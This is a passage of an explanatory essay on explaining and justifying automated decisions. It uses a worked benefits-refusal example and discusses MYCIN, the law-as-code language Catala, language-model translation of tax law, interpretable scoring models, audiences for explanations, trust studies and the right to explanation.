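But MYCIN's rules often left out the medical reasons behind them. One rule recommended two drugs together against serious *Pseudomonas* infections without mentioning that they work better in combination. Another ruled out the antibiotic tetracycline for young children. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), William Clancey recalls writing an essay in 1975, the year he joined the project, on why such a simple rule was so hard to understand. The rule exists because tetracycline builds up in growing bones and teeth and stains the teeth. MYCIN could report that it had applied the rule, but it couldn't give this reason because the rule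 contained only the age and the drug.

Clancey (1981) argues in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* that a rule's justification matters in practice because knowing it lets experts break the rule in unusual cases. Doctors avoid giving tetracycline to young children because it can stain their developing teeth, but a doctor who knows this reason might still give it to a child who would otherwise die. Someone who knows only the rule can't judge when to make an exception.

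The same is true of Ana's law. She needs only Article 2 to show that the office made a mistake. But suppose her son were an apprentice who received a training allowance. Whether the allowance counts as "wages" would depend partly on why the law ignores children's wages, and a list of the rules the program applied would not help with that.

MYCIN's developers had hoped that stating the reasons behind a rule would show why the rule was correct. By 1993, Clancey thought that such statements help people see later why someone wrote the rule and improve it, but don't prove it correct. Catala's designers have a partial answer for legal programs, because their test tool can print a log that links each definition it used to its place in the statute. Readers can then look for the reasons in the usual places, such as court decisions and parliamentary debates.

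### Whose reading of the law?

COHUBICOL's *Catala*, a review by a research project on law and computing, raises the more basic objection that the people who write the code usually have no authority to decide what the law means, yet others may treat their reading as authoritative. The review adds that the code needs constant upkeep because a law's meaning depends on court decisions and fundamental rights as well as its own text. It also argues that some areas of law are too ambiguous for this kind of deduction.

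Vague terms cause trouble even where most of a law is numerical. Bae also examined German rules under which hospitals need a minimum number of cases before they may carry out certain procedures. Whether a hospital qualifies also depends on a judgement about whether insurers have "justified substantial doubts". Among hospital sites below the minimum, the share still entitled to carry out the procedures rose from 34% to 64% within the four years of decisions that Bae studied. A program that only compared numbers would have got many of these sites wrong.

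Discretion raises a similar problem. Suppose Ana's law allowed the office to waive the income limit "in cases of hardship". The program could ask an official to enter "hardship: yes" or "hardship: no". Its code would remain easy to read, but the official would make the decisive judgement outside it. Or a programmer could define hardship as a loss of 30% of income within three months. That rule would be precise and consistent, but no legislature would have passed it. Catala's designers avoid much of this problem by limiting the language to areas such as tax and family benefits, where the law leaves little to judgement.

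The Korean transitional clause doesn't make clear whether companies that were still too big in April 2018 then received the ordinary three-year grace period. Bae wrote the program on the assumption that they did not. The two readings gave different results for 189 of the annual reports. The companies' own statements matched Bae's reading in 130 of these and the other reading in 59. Bae found no court or ministry decision settling the question. A practising lawyer who reviewed the program agreed with Bae's reading but advised presenting both.

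An official who misreads a clause may change their mind when someone argues with them, but a program will apply the same reading to everyone until somebody changes the code. This is a serious objection when nobody outside the office can see the code. It is weaker when the code is shown next to the clause, because a lawyer can then dispute a specific line. Without code, officials would still have to choose a reading, and might not write it down. An office could also have its program flag cases where a disputed reading decides the result.

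### Language models as translators

Writing laws as code by hand is expensive. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US tax agency's Direct File system cost $16 million and took more than two years to build. Researchers are therefore testing whether language models can do the translation.

Early results were poor. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), language models translated both tax rules and individual cases into logic programs. Without expert translations to work from, the larger models all solved at least 10% of the cases, a low threshold. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that 88.8% of the Catala code GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was syntactically valid. This means only that the code follows the language's grammar, as the faulty version of Ana's program also does. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), all of Claude's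 translations of legal text were valid code, but 25.5% of the resulting classifications were wrong.

Han and colleagues gave newer models an easier kind of text: tax forms and their instructions, which officials have already rewritten for ordinary taxpayers. The models wrote a separate function for each box on a form, so anyone holding the form could find the code for a particular line. The researchers then let the models repair their programs in two ways, using example returns from human-written tax software. In general repair, a model revised its program after seeing the results of running it. In box-by-box repair, it rewrote only the functions for boxes with wrong values. Finally, the researchers tested the programs on returns that accountants had prepared independently. These are the shares of 2025 returns on which every box was right:

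| Model | First attempt | After general repair | After box-by-box repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.0% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95.0% | 85.0% |

Opus got 89.3% of the boxes right at its first attempt but only 52.5% of the returns, because one wrong box makes the whole return wrong. On the 2024 forms, it got 92.2% of returns right at its first attempt.

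A program that scores 100% on these returns can still contain errors. The test returns ran only about 73% of the branches in the code, and the remaining branches are the most likely to cover rare household circumstances. Han and colleagues therefore also compared 50 of Opus's functions with human-written versions, looking for either a proof that the two always agree or a case where they differ. They proved that 43 of the pairs always agree. In six of the other seven, Opus had made a mistake. In the last, the human programmer had mistakenly given some widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

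A program's measured error rate also depends on whose answers it is checked against. In Bae's trial, Gemini 3.8 Flash received the relevant Korean provisions and wrote programs that agreed with Bae's own program 98.9% of the time, but with the companies' statements only 89.0% of the time. Someone who had checked the model only against Bae's program would have thought it almost perfect. The model's errors explain little of the difference, since Bae's program agreed with the companies in just 89.1% of cases. Some of the gap comes from facts that the program lacked, such as who owned each company, and the companies may also have made mistakes. Agreement of 89% is also easier to reach than it sounds, because most companies are clearly above or below the limits. Programs that Gemini wrote without any legal text agreed with the companies 86.6% of the time.

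Another approach is to have several models translate the same law and compare the results, which requires no answer key. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no conditions. A solver then searched each pair of trees for combinations of facts that produced different answers. Of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare, about half differed on at least one case. One of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6, then turned selected differences into short stories that a lawyer could judge.

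One such story was about a police system that sorts people by race from their faces. Four models' versions of the AI Act prohibited it and four allowed it. They disagreed because the Act's exception for law enforcement is badly constructed, and legal commentators also read it in different ways. Another disagreement arose because one model wrongly required two conditions where the law requires only one. However, the method can't find errors that all the models share, and the models were given only the provision itself, without the related articles and guidelines that a lawyer would consult.

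Asking a language model to review finished rules isn't enough either. In a small trial in *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), language models reviewed sets of 64 rules, each set containing one rule that could never apply. They found that rule in only two or three sets out of ten, while ordinary automatic checks found every planted fault of this structural kind. Such checks detect contradictions and dead ends within the rules, so they wouldn't detect a missing clause of the statute. If an AI translated Ana's law, a person would still have to compare the code with the law's text.

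### Small models instead of explanations

A learned model has no statute to compare with its code, but its designers can still keep it small enough to read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She objects to the common practice of training a complicated model and then using a second, simpler one to explain it. Nobody would need the complicated model if the simple one always agreed with it. But if the simple model agrees only 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the people in those cases may receive reasons that had nothing to do with the decisions about them.

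Rudin recommends models such as short lists of rules and points-based scores. An invented lender's score might look like this:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past 12 months | +2 |
| Less than a year in the present job | +1 |
| Debts above half of yearly income | +1 |
| Customer for more than five years | −1 |

A computer picks the facts and their points by searching for a small set of whole numbers that predicts defaults well in data on past loans. It also fits a formula that turns the total into a risk of default, here 1 / (1 + e^(3 − total)). A total of 0 means about 5%, 1 means 12%, 2 means 27% and 3 means 50%. The lender refuses anyone with 2 points or more.

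Suppose an applicant has a new job, has been a customer for six years and has missed a payment. Her total is 1 − 1 + 2 = 2, and the lender refuses her. She can do this sum herself and see that without the missed payment she would have 0 points and get the loan. If she never missed a payment, she knows which record to challenge.

Rudin regards the usual objection to small models, that they are less accurate, as largely a myth for data that come as a table of meaningful facts. Her best-known example predicts whether people in Florida will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial score that American courts use. That is good evidence against keeping COMPAS secret, but it doesn't prove that small models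 are accurate in general, since both are wrong about roughly a third of people. With photographs, speech or free text, a few rules about the raw data usually do much worse than a neural network.

A lender can train a simple model and a complicated one, then compare them on the same past loans to see how much accuracy it would lose by using the simple one. If there is no real difference, it has little excuse for using the complicated one. If the complicated model is right about two more applicants in every hundred, the lender has to weigh that gain against the loss to everyone who could have checked a simpler score. Rudin also admits that good small models can be hard to find, and take more computing and knowledge of the subject.

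Being able to read a score doesn't make it sensible, either. In the experiments with apartment prices, people who could see a model's calculation were, if anything, worse at noticing an absurd result. And the table explains even less than MYCIN's rules did. A doctor had a reason for the rule about tetracycline, even though the reason wasn't in the program, but nobody decided that a new job should take away one point. If past loans had shown a link between default and green socks, the table might have a line for socks, and the applicant could add it up as easily as the others.

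A short table can also hide a complicated model. If one line gave two points for "customer quality below 5", and a neural network calculated customer quality, the table would still have only four lines. The applicant could add up her points, but she couldn't check the customer quality number that decided her case.

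## What do developers, auditors and affected people each need to know?

The refused applicant can't check her "customer quality" number, but the lender's engineers can, because they have the neural network and can change her records one at a time to see which ones pushed the number below 5. The score may be explainable enough for them. At the 2020 workshop that Bhatt and colleagues describe, a policymaker called the technical community's definition of explainability "unsettling". That definition meant exposing a model's insides without asking what one was explaining, to whom, and why. The workshop's organisers found that developers were using the existing methods to debug their own models, and that much of the research had yet to reach regulators or the public.

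### Who asks which question?

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition that a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all the elements that matter for explaining it. An element might be a step in a calculation, a physical part or a reason. On this definition, a system is opaque only relative to a person, and people with different purposes need to know different elements. An engineer who can look up every weight in a network may still not know what it has learned.

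To say who needs what, Zednik combines two older schemes. Tomsett and colleagues had distinguished six roles around a learned model, using a lender's risk score as their example. David Marr, who studied vision, had proposed explaining any system that processes information at three levels. The computational level covers what the system does and why, the algorithmic level covers how it does it, and the implementational level covers where, meaning in which physical parts. Zednik matches the roles to the questions roughly as follows:

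| Role | Person at the lender | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Teller who types in the applicant's data | What goes in, and what comes out? |
| Executor | Employee who decides on the loan | Why: what does a score of 0.794 mean for the bank's risk? |
| Decision-subject | Applicant | Why: which facts about me led to this? |
| Data-subject | Earlier customer whose records trained the model | Why: which facts about me does it contain? |
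| Examiner | Regulator or auditor | Why: does it treat a foreign birthplace as a risk? |
| Creator | Engineer | How does it get from the data to the score, and where? |

The difference between asking what a program does and asking why it does it is easy to miss. Zednik illustrates it with an old and probably untrue story about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud. The network sorted the pictures correctly, so a description of what it did would have sounded fine, but it was sorting them by the weather. Answering a why-question requires looking outside the program, at the facts in the world that its outputs correspond to.

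Answering how-questions requires examining the steps between input and output. Where-questions are about hardware and mostly concern engineers, but Zednik gives some exceptions. Applicants may care which country their data are stored in, because laws differ, and investigators of a fatal crash may need to recover data from a self-driving car that no longer works.

Zednik's scheme leaves how-questions to the engineers, but Ana needs an answer to one too. If she asks why the program refused her, an official can reply that her household's income was over the limit. This reply connects the output to a supposed fact about her household. The official believes it, but it is false under the law. Seeing the sum that produced 1,850 euros would settle the argument, and that sum is a step in the calculation.

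Zednik justifies the division by arguing that people own their data, while the provider owns the structures that process it. A lender might defend its model that way, but a benefits office hardly could, because the law lays down the steps.

### From an explanation to a need

In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) describe how an explanation is supposed to help. A method, such as a program that prints its own calculation, provides information. A person works through the information to understand something, and this understanding satisfies a need. The context affects how well the person understands and how well that understanding satisfies the need. If the need remains unsatisfied, someone has to change the method.

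The process can fail at any point. Suppose the benefits office prints Ana's calculation in its letter. If the calculation uses internal codes such as "INC_TOT 1850", she has the information but can't understand it. If it uses plain words but she has never heard of the clause on children's wages, she can follow the sum but won't see that it is wrong. And if the letter arrives after the deadline for objecting, she may understand everything and still not get the benefit. Surveying applicants only on whether they found the letter clear would miss the last two failures.

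Langer and colleagues also distinguish two ways of satisfying a need. If Ana wants a correct program, her need is substantially satisfied when the program is correct, and epistemically satisfied when she can tell whether it is. Either can happen without the other. The office could repair the program without telling anyone, and future applicants would get correct decisions but have no way of knowing it. Or it could tell Ana exactly what went wrong and leave the program as it was.

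Researchers collected these needs from more than 100 publications and sorted them by who has them: users, developers, affected people, the organisations that deploy a system, and regulators. Most of the publications only asserted that explanations would help. For example, of 34 sources that connected explainability with fairness, 31 did not test the connection empirically.

They list "verification", the ability to check whether a system does what it is supposed to do, as a need of developers only. They sorted some needs by common sense because the publications named no group, so it would be unfair to read much into one entry. But the entry reflects a common assumption that checking is work for experts and that affected people mainly want fairness. Ana wants verification too, but only for her own case.

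### Understanding as something a person can do

Langer and colleagues' process depends on understanding, which is hard to observe. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose treating it as a set of abilities that researchers can test. They group these into six clusters, which would look like this in Ana's case:

- **Recognising:** knowing that 1,850 is the income the office counted.
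- **Assessing:** judging that 1,850 is wrong because a child's wages don't count.
- **Predicting:** saying what the program would decide about another household.
- **Intervening:** changing the inputs, or the program, to get a particular result.
- **Explaining:** describing what caused the refusal, or how the program's parts work together.
- **Designing:** specifying a program that would do the job properly.

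The later abilities tend to be harder, but people don't always acquire them in this order. A programmer who had never read the benefits law could explain every line of the office's program but not assess its answer.

Not every explanation should aim for the most demanding ability. Speith and colleagues imagine a job applicant, April, who is rejected by a company after a program ranks her. To find out whether the company treated her unfairly, she needs to assess whether something like her gender influenced the ranking. An auditor, Sam, has to assess the statistics for all applicants and predict whether the program will stay fair. If it isn't fair, a developer needs the ability to intervene in it.

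An explanation can do harm if it gives someone the wrong ability. Suppose the office told Ana only that it would have granted the benefit if her household had earned less than 1,800 euros. She could then predict the program's decision and intervene to change it. Her son could cut his hours and earn 90 euros instead of 150, and the faulty program would accept her next application. The family would have given up 60 euros a month that the law lets them keep, and Ana might not realize that the program was wrong.

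Tests of ability are also more reliable than asking people whether they understand. People often think they understand when they don't, as in the code-reading experiment, so Speith and colleagues rule out self-reports. They suggest asking people to put an explanation in their own words or apply it to a changed case, because someone might repeat an explanation without understanding it, or make a lucky guess.

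To test Ana's ability to assess, researchers could give people ten refusal letters, five of them based on a mistake, and ask them to pick out the five. Someone choosing at random would find two or three of the faulty letters on average. If a new kind of letter helped people find four, it would have improved their ability to assess, whether or not they liked its tone.

One objection to this approach is that people can understand something without having the ability a test requires. Ana might see the mistake immediately but be unable to describe it in the official language. Speith and colleagues accept that abilities don't capture everything about understanding, but say that practical purposes often require the ability anyway. Ana, for example, would need to describe the mistake to object in writing. For other purposes, researchers can use a test that requires less writing, such as sorting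 letters.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes a more radical objection: research should aim directly at goals such as fairness and not get stuck on vague ideas like understanding. Her objection has some merit, because Ana needs the money, and if the office discovered its mistake and paid every household it had wrongly refused, nobody outside it would have to understand anything. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and the people it affects are well placed to do so. Speith and colleagues reply that a separate account of understanding lets researchers specify what an explanation should contribute to each goal.

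### Three explanations of one refusal

The developer who has to repair the benefits program needs to know which line is wrong and how to reproduce the failure. A bug report could consist of this:

```python
for income, is_child in household:
    if is_child:
        limit += 300
    counted_income += income    # wrong: this also runs for children

# This test fails. Expected result: True. Actual result: False.
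assert qualifies([(1700, False), (150, True), (0, True)]) == True
```

The test uses Ana's household, where one adult earns 1,700 euros, a son earns 150 and a child earns nothing. If the developer puts the line that adds the income under an `else`, that line runs only for adults and the test passes. The office can run the same test on every later version, in case somebody reintroduces the mistake.

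An auditor needs to know how far the damage extends and who was responsible. With invented figures, an audit summary might read:

> Version 4.2 of the program ran from 1 March to 31 August and decided 24,000 applications. It counted children's wages as income, contrary to Article 2. When we ran the corrected program on the stored applications, 120 refusals became grants and no grants became refusals. The head of the benefits department approved version 4.2 on 20 February, after a trial with 40 made-up households, none of which included a working child.

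All 120 mistakes went against the applicant, because counting extra income can push a household over the limit but never under it. The auditor could work this out only because the office had stored each person's income separately. If it had kept just the total of 1,850 euros for Ana's household, nobody could have recalculated her case from the files.

Ana needs to know which incomes the office counted, under which rules, and how to object:

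> We have refused your application of 12 May because your household's income is not below your limit. We counted your wages (€1,700) and your son's wages (€150), a total of €1,850. Your limit is €1,200 plus €300 for each of your two children, a total of €1,800. The rules on income are in Articles 1 to 3 of the law, which are on the back of this letter. If you think we have made a mistake, you can object until 30 June, in writing or at any of our offices. Please quote decision 5531, program version 4.2.

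Ana finds out that children's wages don't count only because the office prints all the income rules on the back of the letter, including any that the program didn't apply. If the program composed the letter from the steps it had carried out, it could cite only Articles 1 and 3, because it contains no code for Article 2.

None of these explanations would be enough for the other readers. Ana couldn't understand the bug report unless she knew Python, and even then she wouldn't learn whether the faulty version had decided her case or how long she had to object. The report would show the auditor that there was a mistake, but not whether the mistake had affected one household or a thousand.

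Ana couldn't tell from the audit summary whether she was among the 120. The developer would learn from it that something was wrong with children's wages. That might be enough in a ten-line program, but in one of a hundred thousand lines the developer would still have to search for the cause.

The developer can tell from the 1,800-euro limit in Ana's letter that the program must have registered both children as children, so nobody entered her son as an adult. But the developer can't tell from the letter whether the programmers departed from their instructions or the instructions left out Article 2. An auditor who saw only this letter couldn't tell whether the mistake was a single slip by a clerk or part of a pattern.

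Including the version number in the last line of the letter takes the office almost no effort. Ana has no use for it herself, but if she objects, an auditor can use it to find every other decision produced by the same version, and a developer can use it to find the code that produced hers.

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) sorts explanations by whether they concern a single decision or the whole model, and by whether people receive them before, during or after the decision. Ana needs an explanation of one decision, after it has been made. An auditor could have used an explanation of the whole program before 1 March, when a question about the 40 trial households might have prevented all 120 mistakes.

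### The person who reads on Ana's behalf

Printing the rules on the back of a letter works for a law with three articles, but the rules for most real benefits would fill a book, and Ana would need help from somebody who knew them. Neither Tomsett's six roles nor Langer and colleagues' five groups includes such a helper. McDermid and colleagues come closer, since one of their eight groups consists of lawyers and courts, and they mention that a lawyer may seek compensation for the person affected.

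A legal-aid lawyer needs a different explanation than Ana does. The lawyer already knows that children's wages don't count, and wants to see the figures, the rule the office applied to each, and the version of the program. Ana can supply facts the lawyer lacks, such as her son's age and what he really earned in May. Together they can assess the decision, although neither could alone. An experiment that tested them separately would underestimate how useful the letter was.

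Helpers also see more than one case, so they can notice patterns that Ana's letter alone would not reveal. If three clients with working children come to the same advice centre in a month after version 4.2 refused them, the lawyer has reason to suspect the program and ask an auditor to look into it.

Relying on helpers, however, puts people who can't find one at a disadvantage. Participants in Bhatt and colleagues' workshop discussed a program that screens applications for rented flats. They expected that brokers and well-informed applicants would learn from its explanations how to improve their next application, while disadvantaged applicants would go on being rejected. This was a prediction about a hypothetical program, but a similar gap could easily arise when people object to decisions. People who can find a lawyer would get their refusals corrected, while others would receive the same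 letter without benefiting from it.

So the explanation for the affected person can't be left to the lawyer. Ana has to suspect that something is wrong before she looks for help, and she has to do so before 30 June. Her letter should at least contain enough information for an adviser to spot the problem in a few minutes, and ideally the address of an advice centre.

Workshop participants imagined another kind of helper for hospitals, an "analytic translator" trained in both medicine and machine learning, who would explain a model's behaviour to doctors with no time to study it. A benefits office could use a similar translator who knew both the law and the code. But if the office paid the translator, Ana would have reason to want one of her own.

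### Do explanations stop people from appealing?

A good letter should lead Ana to object when the office has made a mistake. Most experiments on explanations instead measure how people feel about a decision once someone has explained it.

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, some participants were told how the AI worked, others were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. On a seven-point scale, cognitive trust (confidence that the process was reliable) was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Affective trust (the emotional side of confidence) was 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one.

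The intention to appeal also fell substantially, from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who had read how the AI worked and to 4.33 among those who had read how it reached its recommendation. Both groups still leaned slightly towards appealing.

The drop in appeals is good news only if the explanations discouraged hopeless appeals rather than good ones. The press release describes groups that received different explanations, but it mentions no difference in whether the ruling was sound. If there was none, the experiment cannot show which kind of appeal the explanations discouraged.

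Suppose an office refuses 100 people, 20 of them wrongly, and half of each group would object if they got no explanation. The office tries two letters. One is friendly and vague, and the other shows the calculation and the rules:

| | No explanation | Vague letter | Detailed letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections from the 20 wrongly refused | 10 | 7 | 18 |
| Objections from the 80 rightly refused | 40 | 28 | 16 |
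| All objections | 50 | 35 | 34 |

Both letters reduce objections by about a third, so an office that counted only total objections would consider them equally successful. But the vague letter leaves 13 people without money they are owed, while the detailed one leaves two. An experiment can reveal this difference only if it includes wrong decisions.

The Dublin result may be partly of the undesirable kind. The researchers found that explanations increased trust by making the process seem fair, and that feeling respected was the most important part of this, accounting for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust. A courteous explanation of a wrong ruling might make people feel just as respected as one of a correct ruling. Nobody seems to have tested that, and people might read an explanation more critically if their own money were at stake.

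Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court* reports two experiments in which ordinary people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human one. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave decisions that were easier to interpret. The gap seemed to come mainly from beliefs about how accurate the outcome was and how thoroughly the judge had considered the case. This doesn't contradict the Dublin finding, since the two studies compare different things. But if people assume that a decision is accurate because they can interpret it, they may trust a clearly explained mistake more than they should.

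Explanations improve some kinds of perceived fairness more than others. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) compared three conditions with 58 participants. The type of explanation strongly affected whether people thought they had received adequate information. It had a weaker effect on whether they considered the procedure fair, and that effect became only marginally significant once the researchers controlled for characteristics such as gender. People who found an explanation easier to understand weren't significantly more likely to consider the procedure fair, though with so few participants the study could easily have missed a moderate connection. At least some people can find an explanation clear and still object to the procedure it describes.

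All these participants were judging decisions that had no consequences for them. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* reports on 189 defendants in Dutch criminal cases that did not involve AI. Defendants who felt more fairly treated by the court trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the outcome. The connections were fairly strong, with standardised coefficients of 0.50 for trust and −0.45 for protest, where 0 means no connection. These results suggest that the pattern in the imagined cases also exists in real courtrooms. But they don't show that fair treatment made defendants more accepting, because those who were pleased with their sentence may have remembered the hearing as fairer.

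Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) point out in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that people may regard a process as unfair even if it is fair by some objective standard. The opposite mistake is more dangerous for Ana. The office's letter is polite and its sum is clear, so she might consider the procedure entirely fair and never compare the sum with Article 2.

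In the apartment-price experiments, seeing the calculation didn't help participants correct a wrong answer, but they weren't deciding whether to appeal.

Evidence from real cases involving AI is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reviewed evaluations of AI in the UK justice system and found none that examined how AI-assisted processes affected the people whose cases went through them. Evaluators often measured efficiency and how well the tools performed, but seldom whether people understood what had happened to them.

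A benefits office would be well placed to fill this gap by randomly sending each refused applicant one of two versions of its refusal letter. If an audit later revealed a mistake like the one in version 4.2, the office would know which 120 households it had wrongly refused and which of them had objected, so it could see which letter had prompted more objections.

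## Is an account of how the program worked enough, or is a justification owed?

Suppose Ana objects, and the office sends her a full and accurate account of how its program arrived at 1,850 euros and refused her. She now knows what caused the refusal, but the account doesn't justify it. A justification would have to give reasons why the decision is acceptable, and the office has none because there is no reason under Article 2 to count a child's wages.

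### What people get when they ask a judge

Felten drew this distinction in the comments under his Princeton CITP post, after a reader doubted that injustice was a problem of explanation. He replied that when lawyers say a convicted person has a right to an explanation of the sentence, they mean a rationale based on principles that people agree on, not an account of what caused the sentence.

Another reader thought that a judge's explanation is always a justification too, because fairness ought to motivate legal outcomes. Felten answered with the example of a judge in a bad mood because their spouse has crashed the car or their knee hurts. If the mood affects the ruling, the judge will still justify the ruling from the law and sincerely believe that justification, but it won't fully explain what caused the ruling.

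Felten thinks it is still worth requiring judges to give reasons, because this keeps them focused on the factors that ought to matter. Requiring someone to write a letter explaining a program's decision won't make the program decide more carefully, though it might make its designers more careful.

A decision can also be right even though it was made for a bad reason. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines someone who makes a chess move because it leaves the board looking balanced. It may happen to be the best move, but nobody should rely on that player's advice for the next one. Similarly, an algorithm might label a man dangerous because of his race, and he might in fact be dangerous.

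### A rule that is clear but strange

Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can work out in their head what it will do. People find a model easier to follow if it has few inputs, if its output rises or falls steadily as an input rises, and if small changes in an input never make the output jump. A model is nonintuitive if people can see the rule but can't give a sensible explanation of why it works.

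A simpler description may help with an inscrutable model, but it can't help with a rule that is already simple, such as a line for green socks in the lender's points table. If the lender showed an applicant the records of 40,000 past loans, she would be more certain that the pattern behind the rule existed, but she still wouldn't know why it did. She would need a reason for the rule, which more detail about it wouldn't provide.

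Selbst and Barocas argue that people often overlook the difference between explaining a program's rule and justifying it, because their intuition supplies the missing reason. They describe a model for predicting complications from pneumonia, which had linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital's data, because they monitored their breathing, came to hospital earlier and received faster treatment. Anyone who knew a little about both illnesses could see that the model shouldn't treat asthma as protective. If the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead, even a specialist might not have known whether the link was an accident of the data or a discovery.

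People can also intuitively make up a reason for almost anything. One well-known image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies based on snow in the background. The mistake seems easy to explain, since wolves live in snowy places, but a link between snow and huskies would have sounded just as convincing. Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing their article they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow and had to look it up.

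In their view, restricting models to proven causes wouldn't solve the problem, because the causes of human behaviour can be as strange as any correlation. They want developers to document how they made the model, including their aims, the limits they worked under and the alternatives they rejected. A lender that wants to minimise defaults may design a different score from one that wants to maximise profit, and an applicant can't tell from the points table which aim her lender had.

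Such records would show whether the lender had investigated a strange rule before relying on it. If nobody had found a reason for the rule, the records wouldn't contain one, but the lender would at least have to defend using a pattern it didn't understand.

Ana's case shows a different weakness of intuition. Adding up everyone's income is an intuitive way to calculate a household's income, so an official who checked the program's rule against common sense would probably approve it. The official would notice the mistake only by checking the rule against the law.

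### Planning and speaking up

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) gives the best-known philosophical argument that people are owed explanations. It begins with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested and eventually executed without learning what he is accused of. A real example is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The city used its results in deciding whom to dismiss, and dismissed teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs.

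Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. The interest in this case is "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to have a say in the rules, adapt one's behaviour to them, and get mistakes corrected. This interest matters most in institutions that people can't avoid and in which others have power over them.

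To plan ahead, people need to know the rule and what generally helps to satisfy it. To comment on a rule or challenge a decision, they also need the main reasons for the rule or for applying it. Vredenburgh calls this a normative explanation, which is a modest kind of justification. US government agencies already give one when they propose a new rule and invite the public to comment, since few people could respond usefully without knowing what the rule was for.

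Evidence of wrongdoing may not be enough for people to contest a decision. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people with the same evidence but without a lawyer for a father would not have complained. Applicants can't easily judge whether a test result matters for a job unless the employer explains why it is supposed to.

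The cost test is harder to pass. A simple explanation may be too vague to use, and a detailed one for each person may be too expensive to produce. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions give a general description of their rules and provide free experts to help people use it. The Australian government, for example, used an algorithm that looked for welfare debts by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year, so seasonal workers appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they had earned nothing. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could get mistakes corrected without a detailed account of their own case.

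This works only if the description matches what the program really does. If Ana's office described its method by copying out the law, the description would include Article 2 and look correct. If someone wrote it from the code ("we add up the income of everyone in the household"), an adviser could spot the error. No general description could reveal that a clerk had entered Ana's son as an adult. She would need the figures from her own file to see that.

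Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates this duty. If so, an official who refuses someone because of a score, without any idea what the score is based on, may wrong that person even if they never wanted an explanation to help them plan or complain.

### Do people ask more of programs than of each other?

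Critics of a right to explanation object that it holds programs to a double standard. They say it would demand more transparency than people expect from service industries, public policy or even good science. Huang and Grote (2026) summarise this objection in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* and also find it in earlier work by John Zerilli and colleagues. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, see no justification for holding certain automated decisions to this higher standard. They accept that an explanation is occasionally the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

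Whether there is a double standard depends on what people are asking for. Nobody expects an official to supply a record of their brain activity, so it would be odd to insist on the equivalent from a program. But people do expect officials to give reasons. According to *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (Kasirzadeh, 2021), Zerilli and colleagues themselves want explanations of algorithms to take an "intentional stance", which roughly means explaining a system by its beliefs and goals, as one would explain a person. So the objection applies to demands for every internal detail, but not to demands for reasons.

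Vredenburgh's argument applies to any powerful institution, whether or not it uses computers. Under British guidance on workplace discipline, for instance, employers should have clear rules and record their reasons for acting.

Medicine seems to be a counterexample, since doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, as the philosopher Alex London points out. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that those doctors could still say they chose aspirin because it had helped patients with similar symptoms. This reply is weaker than it seems, because a lender could likewise say that its score had been right about similar borrowers. But patients share their doctor's aim and can refuse the aspirin, while a rejected borrower has no such choice and may not care how well the score works on average.

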